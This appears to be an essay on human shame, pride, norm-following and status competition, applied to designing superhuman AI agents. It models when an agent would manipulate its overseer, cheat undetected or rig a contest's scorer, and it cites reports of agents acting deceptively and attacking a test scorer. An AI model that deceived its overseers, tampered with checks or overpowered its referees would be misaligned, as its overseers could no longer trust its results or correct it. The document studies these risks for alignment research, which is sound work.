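The anthropologist Daniel Fessler has traced shame to submission. An ashamed person hunches and looks down, much as a low-ranking ape does in front of a stronger one. He suggests that the feeling first helped to appease superiors, and that people only later came to feel it about breaking rules. Even if he is right about the origin, shame may no longer need a concern for rank. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly, but birds now use them to fly whether or not they need the warmth.

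Byrnes offers another possible explanation for the lowered gaze, that looking away brings relief because eye contact makes the onlooker disapprove more intensely and makes the disapproval hurt more. He allows that the gesture could instead be a separate inborn reaction or a custom.

### One reward behind all of them

Byrnes thinks that a single innate reward, Approval Reward, produces pride and most of what the status theory explains. It is the pleasure you feel when people who matter to you think warmly of you, and the displeasure you feel when they think badly of you. He derives it and three other rewards from the same basic mechanism. If a friend is happy about her holiday, you feel Sympathy Reward, and if she is happy with you, you feel Approval Reward. The signs reverse for enemies, so their misery gives you Schadenfreude Reward and their anger at you gives you Provocation Reward, which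 makes it fun to pick a fight.

The simplest effect of Approval Reward is a wish for credit. A boy clears the table, his mother beams at him, and he wants that to happen again. This can make him helpful, but it can also teach him to hide a broken plate, or to take credit for his sister's work by carrying in the last fork as their mother arrives.

A wish for prestige comes from the same reward. People may be glad to see the boy just because they like him, and since that is pleasant too, he comes to want people to like and admire him in general. Byrnes's older *Social status part 2/2* treats this wish as a separate innate drive, alongside the drive to feel feared. He dropped that view when he concluded that the broader reward produces the wish, among other things. Another of his older posts, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, has carried a notice at the top since June 2026 saying that readers probably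 shouldn't bother with it.

Norm-following is a third effect. If the boy's friends like baggy jeans, they will feel good when he turns up in a pair, and he will notice. Mocking a stranger's skinny jeans also pleases them, because it shows that he is on their side. Byrnes thinks that even people who pride themselves on ignoring convention usually take their norms from someone else they admire, such as a character in a film.

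A reader pointed out a gap in this account of mockery and punishment. Punishing a liar impresses honest people only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, the first person to do it could not have expected approval. Byrnes answers with an example of two sisters whose parents will order either pizza or sushi. The sister who wants pizza gets angry when the other argues for sushi, without trying to impress anybody. After seeing enough quarrels like this, people take anger at someone as a sign of disliking what she does, and then a show of anger can win approval. The answer is plausible, but it needs a second mechanism that turns a rival into an enemy, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out how that mechanism operates.

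Byrnes thinks that pride is often the pleasure of imagining other people's approval. In his account, Approval Reward responds to thoughts as well as to events, so the boy gets a faint version of the pleasure just by imagining his friends' reaction to his jeans, which he can do at any moment. Byrnes suspects that nearly everyone gets into this habit, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, though that number is a guess. When someone important to him compliments one of his own blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it. He eventually realised that as he read each paragraph, he was imagining that person reading it and liking it.

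The imagined audience also affects which desires a person regards as his own. Suppose a man likes reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire people who get outdoors, he will say he wants to walk but is addicted to his book. If his friends are bookish, he will say he wants to read but is too restless. According to Byrnes, this happens because picturing yourself reading in bed means seeing yourself roughly as somebody else would, so you endorse the desires that would look good to others and use willpower to support them. You would also keep those desires if you could redesign yourself. An agent with this reward that could rewrite its own motives might therefore keep whatever its imagined audience admired.

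If Byrnes is right, pride, shame and norm-following don't need a separate status drive, but the reward that produces them also produces a wish for status. His case rests mostly on introspection and everyday examples. Nobody has found the groups of neurons that he thinks distinguish friend from enemy.

### Norms with sources of their own

In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) describe a motive that they think most explanations of conformity leave out. They call it a sense of should, meaning a felt obligation to do what others expect, without hoping for any reward. It might keep someone who badly needs the toilet in their seat for the last twenty minutes of a lecture. They introduce the idea with a passage from Adam Smith, who wrote that someone who wanted approval without wanting to deserve it would merely "wish to appear to be fit for society".

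A student who stays seated so that the lecturer will like her is seeking reputation. A student who stands up to correct a cruel remark, though everyone would rather she kept quiet, is acting on a personal value, which Theriault and colleagues call moral obligation. They argue that reputation can't explain all conformity, partly because people who break conventions are often popular.

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, compared with about 9% in chimpanzees. Theriault and colleagues propose that it saves energy by predicting what will happen, and that wrong predictions use extra energy. As long as you behave as people expect, you can predict fairly well how they will behave towards you. If you climbed onto your chair during a lecture, you would have very little idea what anyone would do next. They propose that people learn to feel anxious before they do such things, and that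 this anxiety is the sense of "should".

The evidence for this theory is indirect, since it rests on a mathematical model. Even if the theory is correct, the sense of "should" would be a poor safeguard in a superhuman agent. People sometimes expect one another to do harm, and the same anxiety would push the agent to meet those expectations. The pressure to conform could also weaken as the agent became more capable, since it might predict a startled audience as easily as a calm one or have so much energy that mistakes hardly mattered.

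In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly asks whether people have a basic motive to follow norms. He calls a norm incentivized when someone follows it to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. For example, a driver who loves speed but stays under 55 miles per hour to avoid a ticket will speed up when she knows there are no police around. A norm is internalized when following it has become an end in itself, so that rewards and punishments make less difference.

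Kelly thinks there is a strong case that the mind has a system for learning, keeping and enforcing norms. He asks where that system gets its motivating force. The force might come from emotions such as disgust and shame, or from other sources such as the urge to imitate, which leads young children to copy more than they need to. It might build on simple good and bad feelings, as Barrett's work on emotion suggests. Or the system might have its own, independent motive.

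He takes the last possibility seriously without claiming it is true. Researchers could support it by looking for a similar motive in other animals, but the usual view is that only humans have a full psychology of norms. Without such evidence, they would have to rule out all the other sources, which would be slow.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes is more sceptical of inborn mechanisms for norms, and argues that people learn much of their norm psychology from those around them. They may learn some of it through approval. According to *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment from early in human history, and so started the spread of norms. A child who learned to share because adults smiled might keep sharing after the smiles stopped. So even if people learn norms through approval, they may not be seeking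 approval when they follow them.

### Cases that separate the motives

Some sociopaths seek dominance but feel little shame. On Byrnes's theory, low arousal weakens their Approval Reward but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. He uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that appeals for pity can be a sign of sociopathy. Most people would find it unpleasant to look pathetic, but Byrnes thinks that for a sociopath, asking for pity is just an effective way to get things.

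If this is right, a person can want dominance without having much capacity for shame. But designers need to know whether the wish for prestige can be separated from shame. Sociopaths don't help answer that question, because Byrnes traces both to Approval Reward and so expects both to be weak in sociopaths.

A person who badly wanted to be liked but never felt guilty would be a better test. A woman who described herself in roughly those terms discussed her case with Byrnes online. He suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it, because she has trouble recognising her own emotions. She remembered an unpleasant pressure in her head after doing something she regarded as very bad, and thought in retrospect that it was a kind of guilt. But she doubted that unnoticed guilt was the whole explanation. One self-description can't settle the question, and any theory that allows for hidden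 guilt will be hard to refute with cases like hers.

Norm-following in private is easier to study. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, describes experiments in which people roll a die that nobody else can see and are paid more for reporting a higher number. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the average report with the 3.5 expected if everyone were honest.

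Suppose people are paid a dollar for each point they claim to have rolled on a die, and the average claim is $4.10. That could happen if 24% of people claimed a six whatever they rolled, or if 72% of those who rolled less than six added a single point. Researchers can tell these patterns apart because the first would produce more sixes and the second would leave very few ones. These numbers are invented, but the Ethics Centre reports that people in such experiments do cheat, though only a little. Effron, who studies organisational behaviour at London Business School, explains that they want the money but don't want to feel like terrible people.

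All three positions can account for this result. Status-seekers might be cautious out of habit, because lies often come to light elsewhere in life. On Byrnes's theory, an imagined onlooker might spoil the pleasure of cheating. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even though you know the spider can't get out. And some people may have internalized a norm of honesty.

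Repeating the experiment many times with the same people might distinguish between these explanations. If their restraint came from a leftover fear of discovery, it should fade as they learned that nobody ever found out. Byrnes is confident only that the restraint exists in the short term. Within hours, a superhuman agent could have more chances to cheat safely than a person has in a lifetime.

An audience can also make behaviour worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them* describes an online experiment in which one person could take part of another's dollar. If he took 90 cents, the owner kept 10. If he did nothing for 15 seconds, he received the whole dollar minus a 15-cent penalty, which left him with 85 cents and the owner with nothing. Doing nothing was therefore worse for both than taking the 90 cents.

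When a third person would judge the taker and could fine him, 51% of takers let the time run out. Fewer did so without a judge. The threat of blame seems to have pushed some people towards the more harmful choice because it looked more innocent. An agent that learned from people's approval could learn to do the same, and allow disasters that it would be blamed for if it caused them.

The third test is pride before a judge who is fictional or dead. Byrnes discusses this in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, which takes up an older proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for machines that do only what their supervisors would want. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress the real Hugh next week by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan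 feels bad before he has done anything.

Here are some made-up scores. Being honest earns 6 points from both the imagined Hugh and the real one. The trick earns 10 points from the real Hugh but −10 from the imagined one. If Alex gives the real Hugh's approval a weight of f and the imagined Hugh's a weight of 1 − f, he prefers the trick when

10f − 10(1 − f) > 6

which is true only if f is more than 0.8. Alex would have to care about the real Hugh's approval at least four times as much as the imagined Hugh's. But a superhuman agent might be able to make the real Hugh adore it, for 1,000 points instead of 10. It would then prefer the trick whenever f was more than about 0.016. The imagined Hugh could still stop it if the agent treated his objection as final, or if he grew more appalled as the manipulation became more extreme.

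Byrnes also describes practical difficulties, which he takes from Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Even a person considers several plans a second, so the real Hugh could not inspect all of an agent's plans. The agent would have to consult a learned imitation of him, and the imitation might be wrong. Hugh might also have no opinion about a plan that involved physics he had never heard of.

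A commenter objected that people who work on things like philosophy or long-term strategy seem to want approval mainly from living people, and that nothing would correct an imagined judge with bad standards. Byrnes replied that he doesn't much care what people mainly do. He thinks some people occasionally act on their self-image even when they expect those they love most to despise them for it, which would show that a brain can work this way. This is a fair reply about what is possible, but it doesn't show that the motive would last in an agent with great power. Byrnes himself thinks the motive grows out of a lifetime of real approval.

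### Which drives designers could leave out

Byrnes sees no use in AI alignment for the drive to feel feared, so programmers could leave it out. He thinks they could probably remove spite too, by having the agent regard everyone as a friend. Such an agent could still fight a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But on his theory, people understand others' feelings partly by briefly feeling something similar themselves, so an agent with no spite at all might misread spiteful people. Designers may therefore have to keep a trace of it, perhaps only during training.

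Designers can't omit the wish for prestige on its own, because on Byrnes's current theory it has no source separate from Approval Reward. If they deleted Approval Reward and kept Sympathy Reward, the agent would want everyone to feel good but wouldn't care whether they agreed to its methods. Byrnes imagines it strapping people to tables and putting them on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to make the agent respect people's preferences and take pride in being honest.

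Designers might try to reward approval of the agent's work but not admiration for the agent. That would be difficult with a copy of Byrnes's circuit, which responds when someone feels good while thinking about the agent, whether she approves of its work or admires the agent itself.

The downside of removing the wish for prestige therefore depends on which position is right. If people have a separate motive to follow norms, as Kelly thinks possible, designers could try to copy it and drop Approval Reward. But nobody knows yet whether such a motive exists, let alone how to build it. An agent that followed norms for their own sake would still need good norms.

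### Two routes to pride

If designers keep Approval Reward, they may be able to influence what the agent is proud of. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways a man called Bob could become a proud wine expert. In the person-first way, his friends or favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their approval. In the desire-first way, Bob loves wine, so he gets excited when he meets someone who talks about it enthusiastically, and he comes to admire her. Since she would think well of a wine expert, he feels proud to be one.

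Byrnes also suspects a more direct connection between loving something and taking pride in it. He knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The boy is overjoyed even if the adult says both before and after watching that he doesn't care. Byrnes used to think the boy was mistaken about what other people like, but a clever machine would soon correct such a mistake. Byrnes now thinks the boy's own excitement may carry over into his thoughts about the adult, whatever he believes about the adult's tastes. This effect could persist in a very intelligent agent, though Byrnes says he is still uncertain.

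He hopes to use the desire-first route to produce honesty. Designers would give the agent a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It would then admire people who explain things truthfully and clearly, and take pride in doing so itself. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty, and he would like to see a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that told people what they didn't want to hear. He fears that the person-first route would teach the agent only to seem honest.

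He admits that he may like this plan partly because the agent would resemble him, and his imagined pessimist doubts that anything so convoluted would survive new technologies and extreme power. Another weakness is that an agent that wants to understand things may not tell others what it learns, just as a good poker player may hate confusion and read her opponents brilliantly but keep her conclusions to herself. Because the desire-first route still relies on Approval Reward, an agent proud of its honesty might also want people to think it is the cleverest agent in the world.

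### When getting caught is impossible

Byrnes's pessimist and optimist disagree about whether pride would restrain an agent that could lie with no chance of discovery, but they agree that fear of discovery would not. As the optimist says, an agent that is merely afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan.

They also argue about slower changes. Suppose an agent wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and takes pride in respecting their norms. It wouldn't drug anyone against their will, but the pessimist fears that it would gradually shift the norms, perhaps without intending to, until people welcomed the drugs. He thinks the goal of maximum pleasure would eventually outweigh the pride in respecting norms, because the goal is definite while the pride is "squishy and slippery".

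The optimist replies that an agent with this pride would notice what it was doing to people's norms and dislike it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, he says, but a single dominant agent could look ahead. The pessimist finds this inconsistent, because pride was supposed to be safe on the grounds that it concerned the agent's conduct, not its effects on the world, and now it has to protect the distant future as well. The optimist answers that an agent could consider its life as a whole, and want both to behave well today and to have led people somewhere good. The pessimist points out that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the right balance between them.

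The optimist then argues that a workable balance must exist. Overwhelming sympathy would lead the agent to drug everyone, and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect, so some strength in between should do some good without overriding the agent's other motives. This argument assumes that the agent's behavior changes gradually as its sympathy increases. But an agent that always chose the highest-scoring plan might ignore people's pleasure up to a certain strength of sympathy and drug them all just above it. The pessimist accepts the argument while noting that it isn't conclusive, and neither of them knows what the right strength would be.

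Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but such a plan could still fail in practice, for example if disapproval stopped affecting the agent. Byrnes thinks someone's disapproval doesn't affect people when they aren't paying attention to her, don't really think of her as a person, see her as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that she is pleased. A neighbour whose fence you have knocked down is hard to ignore because he will come to your door, but a superhuman agent could stop people from confronting it. Designers could prevent the agent from seeing anyone as an enemy or as unimportant, but it might still learn not to pay attention to people, or to believe that they were happier than they were.

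Some developers already ask for good conduct that doesn't depend on approval. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its language models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it, and says that it doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval. In Kelly's terms, Anthropic wants Claude to have internalized norms. The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants, not of what its training has produced, and training can work against such an aim, as OpenAI found when users' ratings apparently helped make ChatGPT more flattering. To check whether a model has internalized a norm, researchers would need to observe it when it was convinced that nobody could observe it.

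## Confining status competition to limited contests

Designers who keep Approval Reward to promote honesty will probably also get an agent with some desire for status. They could then try to limit what the agent competes for. Societies do something similar with ambitious people. A man who needs to beat somebody can join a tennis club, where losing does his rivals little harm.

### Sport, science, commerce and elections

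The pankration, a fighting event at the ancient Olympics, allowed almost everything except biting and gouging, and competitors sometimes died. In *Quest for Excitement* (1986), the sociologists Norbert Elias and Eric Dunning trace how sport became gentler. When English clubs founded the Football Association in 1863, for example, they banned players from kicking one another's shins, and the Blackheath club walked out. Elias and Dunning think such games offer the excitement of a fight with little of the danger.

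Elias also noticed that English gentlemen took up sports with strict rules in the eighteenth century, while their political factions were learning to give up office peacefully. An election turns the struggle for power into a limited contest. The loser keeps her life and property and can stand again in a few years, so she is usually better off waiting than rebelling.

Scientists compete to be first to make a discovery. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why even modest scientists fight bitterly over who discovered something, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He argued that scientists have to give their discoveries away by publishing them, and recognition is nearly all they get in return. The wish for credit therefore leads them to share what they find.

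Albert Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) is a history of the hope that making money would tame rulers and nobles. Montesquieu thought that kings would behave better once merchants could move their wealth abroad using bills of exchange. John Maynard Keynes later wrote that it is better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens, though he admitted that the first is sometimes a means to the second. Hirschman didn't think that events had fulfilled the hope.

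William James's *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910) argued that peace campaigners, whose opposition to war he shared, would fail unless they found another use for the courage and discipline people admire in soldiers. He proposed conscripting young men to work in mines, crew fishing boats in December and wash dishes. Fukuyama similarly thinks that business and sport absorb megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as superior, and he described football's World Cup as Europe's main outlet for the wish to be the top nation. However, winning the World Cup requires defeating other people, whereas James's conscripts would struggle against nature. An agent could likewise win admiration by defeating a disease, without having to defeat any person.

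### Do these outlets reduce violence?

If sport drained off aggression, societies with combative sports should fight fewer wars. The anthropologist Richard Sipes tested this in *War, Sports and Aggression* (1973) by comparing ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones. Nine of the warlike societies had combative sports, but only two of the peaceful ones did. The sample is small, and the comparison can't show that sport makes people warlike, but the result is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

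Modern sport also came too late to have caused most of the decline in violence. Historians estimate that England's murder rate fell by about nine-tenths between the late Middle Ages and the eighteenth century, long before the Football Association existed. Elias himself attributed much of the decline to stronger states and the self-control they encouraged, which could also have made sport gentler.

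Two studies of football are closer to experiments. A country that only just qualifies for a tournament is much like one that only just misses out, so later differences between them probably come from taking part. *Nationalism and Conflict* (2017), by Andrew Bertoli, found that countries that narrowly qualified for the World Cup became more aggressive towards other states. *Building Nations through Shared Experiences* (2020), by Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, found that African countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had less conflict at home over the next six months. Perhaps a national team unites people against foreigners, so the contest redirects their hostility rather than reducing it.

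Elections and trade are harder to study because they tend to flourish in places that are already orderly. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting over the result of Kenya's 2007 election. The European powers were trading heavily with one another when they went to war in 1914.

There is little evidence that outlets for aggression themselves make people less violent. The theory that they drain aggression would also be a poor guide to an artificial agent, which would have aggression to drain only if its designers had given it a drive that built up when unused. It is safer to assume that an agent, like a person, will keep to a contest's rules if it would lose more than it gains by breaking them. That assumption requires only that the agent responds to rewards and penalties, but it means that confining competition to the contest depends entirely on enforcement.

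### Four conditions for a bounded contest

A contest stays limited if it has agreed rules, a referee stronger than the players, losses a player can survive, and prizes that don't help the winner win other contests. Rules alone are not enough. Duellists followed written codes and brought seconds to ensure fair play, but in 1804 Aaron Burr, the American vice-president, killed his rival Alexander Hamilton in a duel.

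Doping is mostly a failure of the referee, since the rules are fairly clear. At the 2014 Winter Olympics, staff at the Russian drug-testing laboratory passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the wall at night and swapped them for clean ones. The host state was helping its own athletes and controlled the laboratory that tested them. It had a reason to cheat because medals bring a government prestige outside sport. An athlete who loses may also lose his living, which makes a banned drug more tempting, especially if he thinks his rivals are using it.

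Scientists agree that inventing data is wrong, but the rules about leaving out inconvenient results are less clear. Enforcement is weak because reviewers usually judge a paper without checking its raw data. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers before junior colleagues reported him in 2011. A young researcher who loses this contest by publishing little may have to leave the profession. Winning also makes it easier to win again. A famous scientist gets more credit than an unknown one for similar work, which Merton called the Matthew effect, and the credit brings money and assistants.

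Using a fortune to gain political power is the plainest breach of the fourth condition. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a society can tolerate considerable inequality in wealth as long as wealth doesn't also buy votes, verdicts and honours. Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's largest private television group when he became prime minister in 1994. A government is supposed to regulate business impartially, but a businessman who wins office can influence how the rules are enforced and help rewrite them. His rivals usually survive their losses, but they may never again compete on equal terms. Money doesn't always win political power, however. Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars seeking the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 and won only the American Samoa contest.

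A superhuman agent would find it much easier than Bloomberg did to turn success in one field into success in another, because the intelligence that wins a mathematics prize would also help it run a company or an election campaign.

### Three designs for an agent

One design would reward an agent for its rank only in set contests, such as a league for diagnosing rare diseases. Admiration outside the league would bring it no reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he has ideas for making a brain-like AGI pursue some goals single-mindedly, but that the goals probably have to be simple, concrete, immediately measurable or about people's feelings. A high league rank might be such a goal. However, he doesn't know how to make any single-minded agent both safe and useful against other dangerous machines.

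Limiting what brings reward also doesn't limit what the agent will do to get it. A chess player who cares only about tournament results could still poison a rival. Designers could forbid poison, but the agent might then look for the closest alternative they had forgotten to forbid, which safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If the agent's drive were copied from the human circuit, switching it off outside the league would also mean controlling what the agent thought about, because Approval Reward responds to imagined as well as real approval.

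A second design would give the agent separate status rankings in many fields, such as medicine and music. Each ranking would count independently, so the agent could fall behind in music without losing status as a doctor. In a group of agents, many could each rank first in some field.

The third design would make the desire for standing satiable by capping its reward, as designers might also do with admiration.

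### When cheating pays

Suppose a correct diagnosis that every other agent has missed earns one point of standing, and an agent can earn 8 points a year fairly. It could instead alter the league's records to give itself 100 points. If the organisers catch it, which happens with probability q, it gets no points and a penalty of 20. Let s be its standing. Under a linear payoff, the agent's reward is

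s

and under a payoff capped at C, it is

min(s, C)

which means whichever of s and C is smaller. The penalty applies in full under both. With the linear payoff, cheating is worth more than playing fair when

100(1 − q) − 20q > 8

which is true if q is less than about 77%. With a cap of 10, the condition is

10(1 − q) − 20q > 8

and q has to be less than about 7%. With a cap of 8, cheating never pays. The table gives the agent's average reward.

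| Chance of getting caught | Playing fair | Cheating, linear payoff | Cheating, cap of 10 | Cheating, cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 40 | −5 | −6 |
| 5% | 8 | 94 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 8 | 100 | 10 | 8 |

The bottom row, where nobody can catch the agent cheating, is the one that matters for a superhuman agent. In that row, cheating gains 92 points under the linear payoff, 2 with a cap of 10, and nothing with a cap of 8. An agent whose dislike of cheating was worth 3 points would therefore play fair under either cap but not under the linear payoff.

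Dividing competition into separate leagues limits cheating less than it seems to. Suppose an agent competes in ten leagues, each capped at 10 points, and fairly earns 8 in each. Rigging one league gains it only 2 points, so a dislike of cheating worth 3 points would deter it. But taking over the computers that keep score for all ten leagues gains 20 points, which outweighs that dislike. The more leagues there are, the more the agent gains from a cheat that works on all of them.

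Caps can also encourage players to collude. A top sumo wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament and normally needs eight wins to avoid demotion, so the eighth win is worth much more to him than the ninth. In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt studied final-day bouts between a wrestler with seven wins and one who already had eight. The wrestler with seven won almost 80% of them, although past results suggested he would win about half. The next time the same two met, he tended to lose, as if returning a favour. Agents that had reached their caps might similarly help others reach theirs. In a diagnosis league, this would be harmless only if the diagnoses were still correct.

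### Wanting to be sure of the prize

An agent with a capped payoff may still want to be certain of winning. Suppose fair play gives it a 95% chance of a prize worth 8, and rigging the league would raise this to 99.9%. Rigging adds only about 0.4 to its average reward, so a dislike of cheating that subtracts 3 would be enough to stop it.

The agent has far more to gain from taking over the league if it receives the prize every year until it loses its place for good. With a 1% chance of losing its place each year, it can expect to hold the prize for 100 years, for a total reward of 800. If taking over the league cut that risk to 0.1%, the agent could expect 1,000 years and a total of 8,000. The cap limits each year's reward but not the total, and the dislike worth 3 is far too small to offset a gain of 7,200.

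Designers could apply the cap to the agent's lifetime total. It could then gain at most 8 by making itself secure, and once it had received 8, it would have nothing left to protect. But it would also have no further status-based reason to diagnose anybody. Designers could instead build an agent that settled for a 95% chance. It would have no need to rig the league, though it might do so if that was the first good enough plan it thought of.

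### Who decides what counts as winning

Even a fair contest can reward the wrong thing. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, thinks that morality and values are in large part a status game, and that people avoid discussing this. He worries that what a group competes over is fairly arbitrary and can become harmful. One community might admire whoever gives the most to the poor, and another whoever denounces the most heretics. In either, a member can gain standing by going slightly further than the others, whether or not doing so helps anyone.

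Groups may become extreme for reasons other than status. Suppose a group has ten members, one at each level of extremity from 1, the mildest, to 10. Their average is 5.5. If the four mildest get fed up and leave, the average rises to 7.5, though nobody has changed their mind or tried to impress anyone. People also hold many of their values sincerely, because they grew up with them or found the arguments convincing.

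Dai's worry applies to contests for agents even if he overstates the role of status among people. The designers choose what to reward, and since they may be competing for status themselves, they might reward whatever makes their agent look impressive. The standard might also drift if the agents could influence what they admired in one another. Agents competing to be the most helpful could start competing to give the most help, and then press it on people who had refused it.

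### A player stronger than the referee

The main objection to relying on contests is that no referee would be stronger than a superhuman agent. The Emperor Nero had the same advantage over the judges at the Olympic Games in the year 67, and they gave him the crown in the ten-horse chariot race even though he fell out of his chariot and failed to finish.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overreached to complete the tasks or appear to (METR 2026). At that time METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed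 mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked. Trying to get a passing score would explain this just as well as seeking status, so the attack doesn't show a status motive.

A referee can sometimes judge players more skilled than itself. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. Contests whose answers are this easy to check would be hard to win by bluffing. But an agent that only wanted the points could tamper with the computer that checks the answers, or frighten the person who announces the result. Other agents might act as referees if together they were stronger than any one player, as a band of foragers is stronger than a bully. But they might also trade favours, as the sumo wrestlers did.

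The remaining possibility is that the agent referees itself. At the 1925 US Open, the golfer Bobby Jones insisted on a penalty stroke because his ball had moved, although nobody else had seen it. He finished level with another player and lost the play-off. Jones wanted to win, but he also wanted to play by the rules. Byrnes's optimist recommends combining desires about results with desires about one's own conduct. An agent with Jones's attitude would be safe even in a contest it could easily rig, but because of that attitude rather than the contest.

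A contest could still be useful while people were stronger than the agent. They could give it low-stakes chances to cheat in ways that only it could report, and see whether it owned up. The golfer Bobby Jones was in that position when his ball moved and nobody else could have reported it.
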